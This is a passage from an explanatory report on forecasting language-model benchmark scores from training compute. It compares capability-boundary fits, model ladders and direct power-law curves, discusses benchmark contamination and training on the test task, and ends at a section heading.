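In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues varied the compute cutoff between the runs used for fitting and those used for testing. They counted a forecast as a success if its average relative error was below 10%. A simple power law from compute to accuracy was the most robust method, followed closely by the broken power law. Two-stage methods became reliable only when fitted to runs with much more compute.

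This looks like the opposite of the frontier backtest, where predicting through PC-1 reduced the error. The data may explain the difference. Pimpale's second step could use many models that the frontier fit had excluded. In a controlled set of runs, a direct fit already uses every run, so an extra stage may add more error than it removes.

Extrapolating from very small model families remains risky even with newer methods. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts the accuracy of the largest model in a family from smaller models, using results from tests in which the models receive hints. Its average forecast beat the baseline in 17 of 19 comparisons. But one extrapolation from just two Qwen2.5 models predicted close to 100% accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%.

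## Curves fitted to the best models at each level of compute

Pimpale and colleagues estimated the frontier from a handful of record-setting models. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of models, most of them fine-tuned versions of open base models, to estimate what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training methods. For each benchmark, they fitted a capability boundary, a sigmoid in log compute that lies above about 98% of the models at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, very few later models scored above the boundary fitted to earlier ones, but on MATH Level 5 the boundary kept rising. The evidence for stability is weaker than these results suggest, because the main test barely penalizes a boundary that is too high.

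### Many versions of the same base model

The data consist of about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and about 2,000 new evaluations by the team. The released leaderboard table has 4,576 entries, of which 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed for the 6 × N × D rule. For the new evaluations, the team tested popular open models that its testing software could run, plus official releases from late 2025 such as Allen AI's Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

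Each model's compute figure is the pretraining compute of its base model, excluding post-training. All fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, of which the leaderboard sample contains at least 633, are therefore assigned 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Having many versions of one base model was a nuisance in the regressions by Mertens and colleagues, but it is useful for estimating a capability boundary because it shows how well the same base model can perform after different kinds of post-training.

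### Pinball loss

Zhang and colleagues fit the curve near the top of the data by using pinball loss, which weights misses above and below the curve differently. At the 98th percentile, a model scoring r points above the curve adds 0.98 × r to the total loss, and a model scoring r points below adds 0.02 × r. A 10-point miss therefore adds 9.8 if the model is above the curve and 0.2 if it is below. Least squares gives misses of the same size equal weight in both directions, so its curve runs through the middle of the data.

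For models with the same compute, raising the curve by one point lowers the loss by 0.98 for each model above the curve and increases it by 0.02 for each model below.

| Models above the curve | Models below | Loss saved | Loss added | Better to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 2.94 | 1.94 | Raise the curve |
| 2 | 98 | 1.96 | 1.96 | Leave it |
| 1 | 99 | 0.98 | 1.98 | Lower the curve |

The total loss is lowest when two of the 100 models are above the curve, which puts the curve at the 98th percentile. When the models span many levels of compute, minimizing the total loss sets all four constants of the sigmoid at once.

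In practice, the team replaced the sharp corner at r = 0 with a smooth bend, which makes the minimum easier for a computer to find. With scores as fractions of 1, the smoothed loss is

(1/κ) × ln(1 + e^(κr)) − 0.02 × r, with κ = 50

where r is now negative for models below the curve. The smoothing has a side effect. A model 2 points below the curve now pulls it upward about 25% as hard as a model well above it, and a model 5 points below about 6% as hard. The curve has to climb until few models are that close underneath, so it ends up above more than 98% of them.

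The share of scores below each curve depends on how tightly the scores bunch together. On the models used for the fit, the curves sit above 98.6% of the scores on MATH Level 5 and above 99.9% on GPQA. In a copy of the leaderboard's results on Hugging Face, MATH Level 5 scores run from 0 to 71%, but GPQA scores only from 21% to 47%, so a few points of smoothing matter much more on GPQA. The GPQA boundary is therefore close to a smoothed maximum. Setting κ = 200, which follows the sharp corner more closely, changes the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP by up to 3.3 points.

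### Why not take the maximum

Taking the best score at each level of compute is the most direct way to find an upper edge, but the best score tends to rise with the number of models. If scores at some level of compute follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 models will average about 55%, the best of 100 about 65% and the best of 1,000 about 72%. The 98th percentile is 60.5% regardless of the number of models. A curve through the maxima would bulge upward at the compute of Llama 3 8B simply because so many people fine-tuned it.

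One odd model can also set the maximum. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best versions of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. Its BBH score is the highest on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes models more than 70 times as large. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. They note that other developers can usually reproduce a real improvement in method, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions.

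A percentile limits the effect of such outliers only where there are enough models. The leaderboard sample has at least 47 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and one outlier among 47 would be slightly more than 2% of them. An outlier affects the sigmoid less than it would affect a percentile taken at that level of compute alone, because the sigmoid also has to fit models with somewhat more and somewhat less compute.

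### Scores attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP

The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more compute than it took to train Llama 3 8B. The median column comes from fitting the same kind of sigmoid to the same data at the 50th percentile.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Attainable score | Median score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | – | 82.8% | 53.8% | 29 |
| BBH | Varies by task | 70.0% | 55.1% | 15 |
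| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 56.3% | 40.8% | 16 |
| MATH Level 5 | – | 53.9% | 20.6% | 33 |
| MuSR | About 34% | 53.5% | 42.0% | 12 |
| GPQA | 25% | 42.4% | 31.5% | 11 |

These raw scores make the multiple-choice tests look easier than they are. After correction for guessing, the attainable score falls to 51% on MMLU-Pro and 23% on GPQA. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* similarly notes that MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro look hardest on raw average scores, but MATH Level 5 and GPQA are hardest after correction. MuSR's chance level is an average because its three parts have two, three and five options per question, according to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*.

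The gap between the attainable and the median score is much larger on IFEval and MATH Level 5 than on the other four benchmarks. Post-training also raises scores most on these two, according to Zhang and colleagues. Both require the model to write out an answer, while the leaderboard scores the other four by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. A base model that knows the material can still do badly at writing an answer in the required form, so post-training can improve its score more on these two.

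### Base models are less orderly

The team also looked at official base models before post-training. With the models in order of compute, the score fell from one level to the next in about 30% of steps. Along the upper edge of the post-trained models, it fell in only about 5%. (The fitted sigmoid can't fall, so the 5% presumably describes a less constrained estimate of the edge.)

This supports fitting the curve to the best models, but the comparison is biased towards that approach. Each base model contributes one noisy score, while a high percentile can draw on hundreds of models at the same level of compute. Some of the extra regularity would therefore appear even if post-training only added random variation.

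The team also reduced the six benchmarks to principal components, much as Ruan and colleagues did with their own benchmarks. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Differences between models on the other two must come mostly from other factors, such as training data or post-training.

### The rolling test

To test whether the boundary changes over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next, for three tests per benchmark. Each fit uses a single period, unlike the expanding window in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

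If the distribution of scores at each level of compute stayed the same, at most about 2% of the later models should score above the earlier boundary. The team's released code and data give these shares:

| Benchmark | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| IFEval | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
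| BBH | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| MuSR | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Drift on MATH Level 5 exceeds 2% in every test, so its boundary was still moving in early 2025. IFEval's drift comes almost entirely from the first test, and by the third its old boundary was, if anything, too high. Drift on the other four benchmarks stays below 2% throughout. Timing seems to cause the difference, because randomly shuffling the models among the periods removes most of it.

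The result for MMLU-Pro agrees with the regression by Mertens and colleagues, which found no shared progress between its last two release periods. The two studies mostly use the same leaderboard, so their agreement is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

The drift on MATH Level 5 has several possible explanations. Developers may have found better ways to post-train models for mathematics, or test questions may have leaked into training data, although the team found no clear sign of leakage in a separate check on a newer mathematics exam. The mix of base models also changed. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B account for 299 of the 436 models built on common bases in the first period. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models number 14 in the second period, then 247 and 455 in the next two.

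The largest miss in the last test fits this third explanation. Among new models trained with around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that includes Qwen2.5 3B, 17.5% scored above the old MATH Level 5 boundary. If Alibaba's pretraining data made the difference, a developer couldn't expect to get the same score just by applying the latest post-training methods to an older base model. The boundary can't distinguish better pretraining data from better post-training, because both raise the score at the same compute.

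Three tests between neighbouring periods also can't rule out slow change. If the boundary rose by a point every three months, it could pass each test, yet a curve fitted at the start would be several points too low after two years.

### What the test misses

The main measure of reliability is coverage error, the gap between 98% and the share of later models that fall below the boundary. Zhang and colleagues report that it stays below 2 percentage points on the four stable benchmarks. But a boundary that is too high can never have a coverage error above 2 points, because at most 100% of models can fall below it. On GPQA, the team split the later models by compute into 18 groups over the three tests, and in 16 of them no model was above the boundary. Those groups show that the boundary wasn't too low, but not how much lower it could be.

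The sigmoid's coverage error averages 2.2 points over all six benchmarks. A boundary set at 100% accuracy for every model on every benchmark would have a coverage error of exactly 2 points.

Pinball loss penalizes a boundary for being too high, because every model below the boundary adds 2% of its distance from it to the total loss. With typical scores around 40%, a boundary at 100% would have a loss of about 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. The team compared the sigmoid with three alternatives: a constant that ignores compute, a separate level for each range of compute, and an I-spline, a flexible curve that can only rise. The losses below are in thousandths.

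| Boundary | Loss, same period | Loss, next period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Separate levels | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

On later models, the sigmoid's loss is only 21% lower than the constant's, but much of the loss is unavoidable. Even a perfect estimate of the 98th percentile has 98% of the models below it, and all of them add to the loss. In the same-period results, the most flexible curve still had a loss of 4.00, and the sigmoid achieved 94% of that curve's improvement over the constant.

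The sigmoid reduces the loss on later models by 1.3 thousandths, which is equivalent to lowering the constant by 6.5 points on average without any more models scoring above it. This gain is modest, and it is probably smaller on GPQA and MuSR, where all the leaderboard scores lie within about 30 points of each other and a constant is already a decent guess. A developer who wants to know what a very small model can do would benefit more than the average suggests, because a constant set by the best large models would be far too high for it.

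The sigmoid and the I-spline perform almost equally well, so little is lost by using the sigmoid's simpler shape. The separate levels do nearly as well, so the data don't strongly favour an S-shape over other rising curves.

A more important limitation is that the team tested each boundary only within the earlier period's range of compute, to avoid extrapolating. The leaderboard data end at about 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rolling test therefore supports using a boundary to judge what a new model should achieve if its training compute falls within the range already covered. It offers no evidence about training runs larger than any in the sample, where developers would most want a forecast.

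### Fitting the edge with fewer evaluations

Running thousands of models on six benchmarks is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also worked out which models to test when the budget is limited. They assume the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, then pick the models that would minimize the fitted curve's average uncertainty across the range of training compute.

The method depends on how much the curve at log compute z responds to each of its four constants:

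j(z) = (1, σ, Lσ(1 − σ), Lσ(1 − σ)z)

The entries correspond to the floor y₀, the height L, and the parameters a and β, which set the midpoint and slope. At very low compute, σ is near zero, so only the first entry matters and a model there gives information only about the floor. Near the top of the curve, σ is close to 1 and a model constrains the ceiling, y₀ + L. Only models in the middle give much information about a and β. A good selection therefore needs models from all three regions.

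If M is the sum of j(z)j(z)ᵀ over the selected models, the variance of the curve at z is roughly proportional to j(z)ᵀM⁻¹j(z). The method averages this over the centres of the compute ranges and adds a bonus for spreading the models evenly among the ranges. It picks models one at a time, choosing the one that improves the result most per unit of cost. It doesn't use benchmark scores, so among models with the same compute and size, it doesn't favour strong or weak ones.

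The error on the next period fell quickly as the budget grew, then levelled off once it reached between 20% and 50% of the full budget. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough to get almost the same curve as the full budget. These benchmarks have the narrowest ranges of scores, so there was less variation for the curve to capture.

### What a 13-billion-parameter model can reach

The team fitted another model to see how the attainable score depends on size and release date. It uses the number of parameters in place of compute:

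logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here q is the 98th percentile score, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The variable g is 0 up to 13 March 2025 and 1 afterwards, so the effect of size is β before that date and β + θ after it. The results for a model with 13 billion parameters are:

| Benchmark | Attainable score, earliest date | Attainable score, latest date | Effect of size before | Effect of size after |
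|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Small models have nearly reached the ceiling on MATH Level 5, but they remain well short of it on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, and larger models keep an advantage there. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the size of a late 13-billion-parameter model raises the attainable score from 94% to 96% on MATH Level 5 and from 52% to 60% on MMLU-Pro. Size has a larger effect on the logit on MATH Level 5, but the score is already too close to the ceiling to rise much.

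The rise on MMLU-Pro is compatible with the stable boundary in the rolling test, because the MMLU-Pro comparison covers a longer time and holds parameters fixed instead of compute. Developers now train models of a given size on far more text, which takes more compute. Llama 2 13B took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Qwen2.5 14B took about ten times as much. The attainable score at 13 billion parameters can therefore rise even if the curve relating attainable score to compute stays the same.

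On MATH Level 5, the change is too large for extra compute to explain much of it. The change also makes the 53.9% in the earlier table out of date, because that figure comes from a single curve fitted to leaderboard models from all four periods. A developer who used it to plan a model in late 2025 would have set their accuracy target far too low.

The exact sizes of these changes are less certain, partly because the selection of models changed on the same date that g switches. The leaderboard closed then, so nearly all the later models come from the team's own selection of popular models and official releases. Many recent models are also reasoning models, which do better at mathematics without having more parameters.

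Larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones on MuSR, but the attainable score of post-trained models rose with size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more potential for multi-step reasoning even when their base versions score about the same.

### Newer families and closed models

The leaderboard boundaries also held fairly well for models that the leaderboard never included. Some of these models come from families that were released after the leaderboard closed or were missing from it, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, SmolLM3, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Olmo and Nemotron. The old boundary stayed above the best new results on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was MATH Level 5, where several new models scored well above the boundary, mostly at the high end of the compute range. Models with less compute showed little sign of a general improvement on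 that benchmark.

This check is useful because the base models are new, so it doesn't depend on more versions of Llama 3 8B. Like the coverage test, though, it can only detect a boundary that is too low. The GPQA and MuSR boundaries were already above nearly every model used in the fit, so later models could improve somewhat without crossing them.

For closed models, the team fitted curves to Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results, using the models with known compute. The sigmoid had a loss of 0.0054 and the I-spline 0.0053, so the sigmoid seems to describe the upper edge about as well as a more flexible curve. The two were similarly close on MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores from LifeArchitect.ai, the website that is also the source of the doubtful compute figure for GPT-4.5. All of these fits were to models already in the data, so they test the shape of the curve and not its forecasts. In Epoch AI's results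 for MATH Level 5, the team saw no pattern of higher scores with more compute, so the sigmoid isn't much use on that benchmark.

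## What controlled training runs show about the scatter

When one team trains every model on the same data, it knows each model's compute exactly, and differences between developers can't affect the scores. Accuracy is then much easier to predict. In one such study, forecasts for models with up to seven times the compute of those in the fit were off by 2 points on average. In another, forecasts for models with 80 and 200 times the compute were off by about 4 points, although errors on some benchmarks exceeded 10. Most of the scatter around pooled curves therefore probably comes from differences in how developers train their models.

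### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens (1.6 × 10²³ FLOP), and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens (3.9 × 10²³ FLOP). To make the predictions, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same data mixture, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models combined.

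Small models often score close to chance, so the team used loss as an intermediate step, as the 2020 forecasts from GPT-3 had done. Here the loss is specific to each benchmark. It measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, in bits per byte of text. The first step predicts this loss from the numbers of parameters and tokens, using the Chinchilla formula with new constants for each benchmark. The second step turns the loss, L, into accuracy with a sigmoid:

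accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The constant k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The team fitted the first formula to the 16 finished models and the second to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which kept the fitted sigmoid reasonable on noisy benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
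|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
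| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

Errors are at most 2.1 points on the first four benchmarks and average 6.9 points on the other four. On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low. For the 7B model, the first step predicted a loss 7% too high. The second step would have underestimated accuracy by 8% even with the correct loss, and together they underestimated it by 17%.

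The team left out two more benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because accuracy on them didn't rise steadily along the ladder. For the 7B model, the complete forecast had a relative error of 1.8% on BoolQ and 8.9% on WinoGrande, so including them would barely have changed the average of 5.9%.

Training models with the same recipe doesn't remove the noise from testing them on few questions. The 13B model scored slightly lower than the 7B model on OpenBookQA despite using 2.4 times as much training compute. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

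Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking how much a benchmark's results fluctuate over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, but this fluctuation is a weak warning sign of forecast error. Across ten benchmarks, fluctuation in loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model, which falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande. The correlation with the error of the complete forecast is only about 0.32, even with WinoGrande included.

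The published errors may also be somewhat too low, because the team compared several methods on the target models. Using ordinary loss on web text as the intermediate step, rather than benchmark-specific loss, gave a lower average relative error for both targets (3.0% versus 5.9% for the 7B model, and 5.4% versus 6.1% for the 13B). The team preferred the benchmark-specific loss because it worked better on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most.

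### How wrong answers affect accuracy

These tests score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options. A model can therefore give the right answer a higher probability than before and still switch to a wrong one, because the wrong one's probability rose more. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this weakens the link between accuracy and compute.

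Take an invented question with four options and four models from one family:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability of right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two wrong options together | Right option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 40% | Right |
| 10²² | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 30% | Wrong |
| 10²³ | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 42% | Wrong |
| 10²⁴ | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 60% | Right |

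The scoring has four steps:

1. The model assigns a log-likelihood to the right answer. Here the values are −4.6, −4.0, −3.2 and −2.4, which rise with every increase in compute. Their rank correlation with compute is 1.
2. Exponentiating gives the probabilities in the second column. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is still 1.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all four options gives the right option's share. The second model now ranks below the first, and the correlation falls to 0.8.
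4. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. The results are right, wrong, wrong and right, and the correlation is zero.

The first and third models give the right option about the same share of the probability, but only the first answers the question correctly. A model always answers correctly when that share is above 50%. Below 50%, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

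Schaeffer and colleagues measured these correlations question by question in five model families, including Pythia and OLMo. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions were above 0.75 after the third step, and converting the shares to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further. Each correlation was calculated within one family or along the training of a single model, so differences between developers can't explain the lower correlations.

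Ties alone cause part of the final drop. If the seven smaller models in a family of eight get a question wrong and the largest gets it right, accuracy never falls as compute grows, but the rank correlation is only 0.58 because seven of the models are tied. The drop at the third step is better evidence that wrong options matter, since shares can take any value and so rarely tie.

The effect on a whole benchmark is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out, because the average probability on wrong options isn't enough to tell whether any one of them is more probable than the right answer. But a benchmark's total score can still be predictable if the relationship between the average loss on right answers and accuracy stays stable. It did on MMLU, where the ladder's sigmoid, given the target models' actual losses, predicted their accuracy to within 0.5%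 relative error. On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid's predictions from actual losses were 5.5% and 7.6% too low.

Including the incorrect answer options isn't an easy fix either. When Bhagia and colleagues used a loss that covered all the options, their relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to 18–20%. Schaeffer and colleagues think a successful method would have to predict every option on every question separately, and they don't know whether that is possible.

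### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple modelled accuracy directly from compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For their main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted their two-constant curve, −log Q = A/C^α, to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

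The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The broken power law, with more constants, had an average error of 2.5 points. Four of the benchmarks also appear in the ladder study:

| Benchmark | Ladder, about 80 times more compute | Ladder, about 200 times more | Direct curve, up to 6.7 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
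| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The ladder extrapolated much further beyond the fitted models, which could explain its large errors on ARC. But distance can't be the only cause, since its forecasts were more accurate on HellaSwag and PIQA.

The two studies also had different results for the intermediate step. Krajewski and colleagues found an average relative error of 2.0% for the direct curve and more than 6% for two-step methods. This comparison seems to cover only some of the benchmarks, because the direct curve's error over all twelve was 4.7%. In the ladder study, a single formula that predicts accuracy from parameters and tokens did worse than the two-step method on four of eight benchmarks.

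The difference may come from the data. The ladder's single formula had seven constants, estimated from 16 small models, some of which scored near chance. Krajewski's curve had two constants and was fitted to many more models, after the team dropped results less than 5 points above chance. A direct curve seems to work well once accuracy has clearly begun to rise, but loss is more informative before that.

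Krajewski and colleagues also varied the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, using

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The average error on held-out models was 1.8 points, even though some of them were trained on 160 tokens per parameter, more than any model in the fit. The way developers divide compute between model size and data therefore has a fairly predictable effect on accuracy when both are known, but this effect appears as scatter around a pooled curve based on compute alone.

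Differences in the training data had a much larger effect on some skills. The team trained more models on C4, a collection of web text, using up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Accuracy on eight general benchmarks still followed smooth curves, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. The held-out models trained on the original mixture scored about 58% on GSM8K and 33% on HumanEval, judging by the published errors. Those models had more compute, but the C4 models showed no sign of learning these skills at any compute level tested.

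### Do the optimists and sceptics disagree?

Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks. They examined a different question from the Apple researchers, under different conditions, so their result does not necessarily contradict Apple's.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many tasks improve smoothly? | How accurate are forecasts for larger models? |
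| Horizontal axis | Loss on held-out text | Training compute |
| Training data | Several collections of text | One mixture, then C4 separately |
| Tasks | 46, including BIG-bench tasks | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Result | 18 of 46 tasks | Average error of 2.0 points |

Unlike compute, loss depends on the text used to measure it, so the choice of text can change a plot of accuracy against loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another collection. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

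Testing errors can also look like irregular scaling. One version of the software used for the 46-task results had errors in its answer key for SIQA. Lourie and colleagues excluded SIQA from their analysis for this reason, but a researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that accuracy on SIQA doesn't improve with scale.

Three studies found different results on WinoGrande, but all can be correct because they covered different ranges of compute. Accuracy was still at chance at 10²⁰ FLOP in the small runs by Wang and colleagues, and it didn't improve steadily in the OLMo ladder, which reached about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Krajewski and colleagues used larger models and predicted accuracy to within 1.2 points, at a score of about 73%.

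The disagreement is therefore mostly about the conditions under which performance scales predictably. Krajewski and colleagues warn that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that BIG-bench-style collections may improve in jumps. Lourie and colleagues accept that some tasks scale predictably and advise checking each one in the setting where it will be used. Neither study shows what share of the 46 tasks would become predictable with larger models and a single recipe. We can't infer that share from Apple's low average error, which was measured on a much smaller set of well-known benchmarks.

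### A forecast that was 2.7 points too high

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied what happens when a language model rewrites part of the training text, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. They fitted a logistic curve to 607 question-answering scores, each an average over ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. The curve accounted for model size, number of tokens and the share of rewritten text.

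Within the fitted data, the typical error was only 0.45 points. The team then trained a model with 10²² FLOP, at least 33 times the compute of any model in the fit. The curve predicted 64.7% accuracy, and the model scored 62.0%. This 2.7-point error was six times the typical error within the fit, so the fit error was a poor guide to the forecast error.

The fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the team allowed, and another constant was at its lower limit. The highest score in the fit was 51.3%, so the data contained little information about the upper part of the curve. A ceiling that is too high would produce an overestimate like this one, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because the model's loss on the same questions was also 4% worse than a separate curve had predicted.

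The team trained four other models that show the effect of data at fixed compute. Each had 21.9 billion parameters and was trained on 76 billion tokens, and only the share of rewritten text in the training data differed.

| Share of rewritten text | Question-answering accuracy | Mathematics loss | Code loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.9% | 1.328 | 1.042 |
| 32% | 62.2% | 0.842 | 0.587 |
| 50% | 62.0% | 0.820 | 0.568 |
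| 100% | 59.4% | 0.800 | 0.529 |

The losses are in bits per byte, and lower is better. Rewriting all the text cut the mathematics loss by 40% and halved the code loss, but lowered question-answering accuracy by 2.5 points. With half the text rewritten, average accuracy was stable, but accuracy rose by 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge and fell by 1.3 on HellaSwag.

Roberts and colleagues also tested SmolLM2-1.7B, the base version of the small model that did the rewriting. It scored 61.7%, almost the same as the model trained without rewritten text, but took about 11 times as much compute to train. Part of this gap arises because SmolLM2 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, an inefficient use of compute for such a small model. Adjusting both models for this with the original Chinchilla constants narrows the gap to about fivefold. The remaining gap must come from other differences between the models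 or from the limits of the adjustment.

### How much of the scatter comes from recipes

A rough estimate compares the typical residual with one recipe, r, with the typical residual in a pooled fit, p. If the sources of scatter are independent, the share due to differences between developers is

1 − (r/p)²

On MATH Level 5, the ten-model pooled fit had a residual of 10.7 points. None of these controlled studies reports accuracy on that benchmark, but Krajewski's curves had a typical residual of 1.1 points on the models used to fit them. If that figure applied here, differences between developers would account for 99% of the scatter. Using the GSM8K forecast error of 5.6 points instead gives 73%. On GPQA Diamond, the pooled residual was 5.4 points, and the limited number of questions alone could produce a residual of about 3.5 points, so differences between developers would account for at most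 about 60% of the scatter.

The model families studied by Ruan and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Fitting a separate line to each family raised R² for their combined capability score from 0.79 to 0.99. After adjustment for the 22 extra constants, the separate lines remove about 92% of the residual variance. Errors in compute should be small because the developers published their models' sizes and token counts. But the combined score averages eight benchmarks, which cancels some of the noise in each one.

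Some differences between developers are not part of the recipe. Compute estimates for closed models can be several times too high or too low, and developers sometimes test their models with different prompts. In the MMLU-Pro regression by Mertens and colleagues, developer and release period explained only about 31% of the variance that remained after accounting for compute. That figure probably underestimates the effect of recipes, because a single average per developer misses fine-tuning by other people and changes between the developer's model families.

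Differences in training recipes therefore probably cause well over half of the scatter on large benchmarks when the compute figures are accurate, and perhaps half on a small one like GPQA Diamond. No experiment has measured this share directly. The controlled studies also stopped at pretraining, so they can't show how much more scatter comes from differences in fine-tuning.

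## What happens when every model is prepared for the test

At equal pretraining compute, open models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Both leads disappeared when researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it. Compute then explained almost all the variation in scores. In a pooled fit, some of the apparent benefit of a better recipe may therefore come from training data that resembles the test. The leads shrank less on some harder benchmarks, and the experiment covered only open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

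### Why newer models might score higher

A newer model can outscore an older one trained with the same compute for several reasons. Its developer may have found better data or methods that improve performance on nearly every task. Its training data may contain more material like the test, such as multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic problems. Or the test questions themselves may have leaked into the training data.

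Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call practice on material similar to the test "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, and compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Some developers do it openly. The Qwen and MAP-Neo teams put instruction data into pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

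The explanations lead to different predictions, at least roughly:

| Explanation | Lead after every model gets the same practice | Lead when the same questions appear in another format |
|---|---|---|
| Better training in general | Remains | Remains |
| More practice on similar material | Shrinks or disappears | Depends on the format |
| Leaked test questions | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |

Leaked questions should still help after the extra practice, because practising on other questions doesn't give the remaining models the leaked answers.

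### Tuning 56 models on the same data

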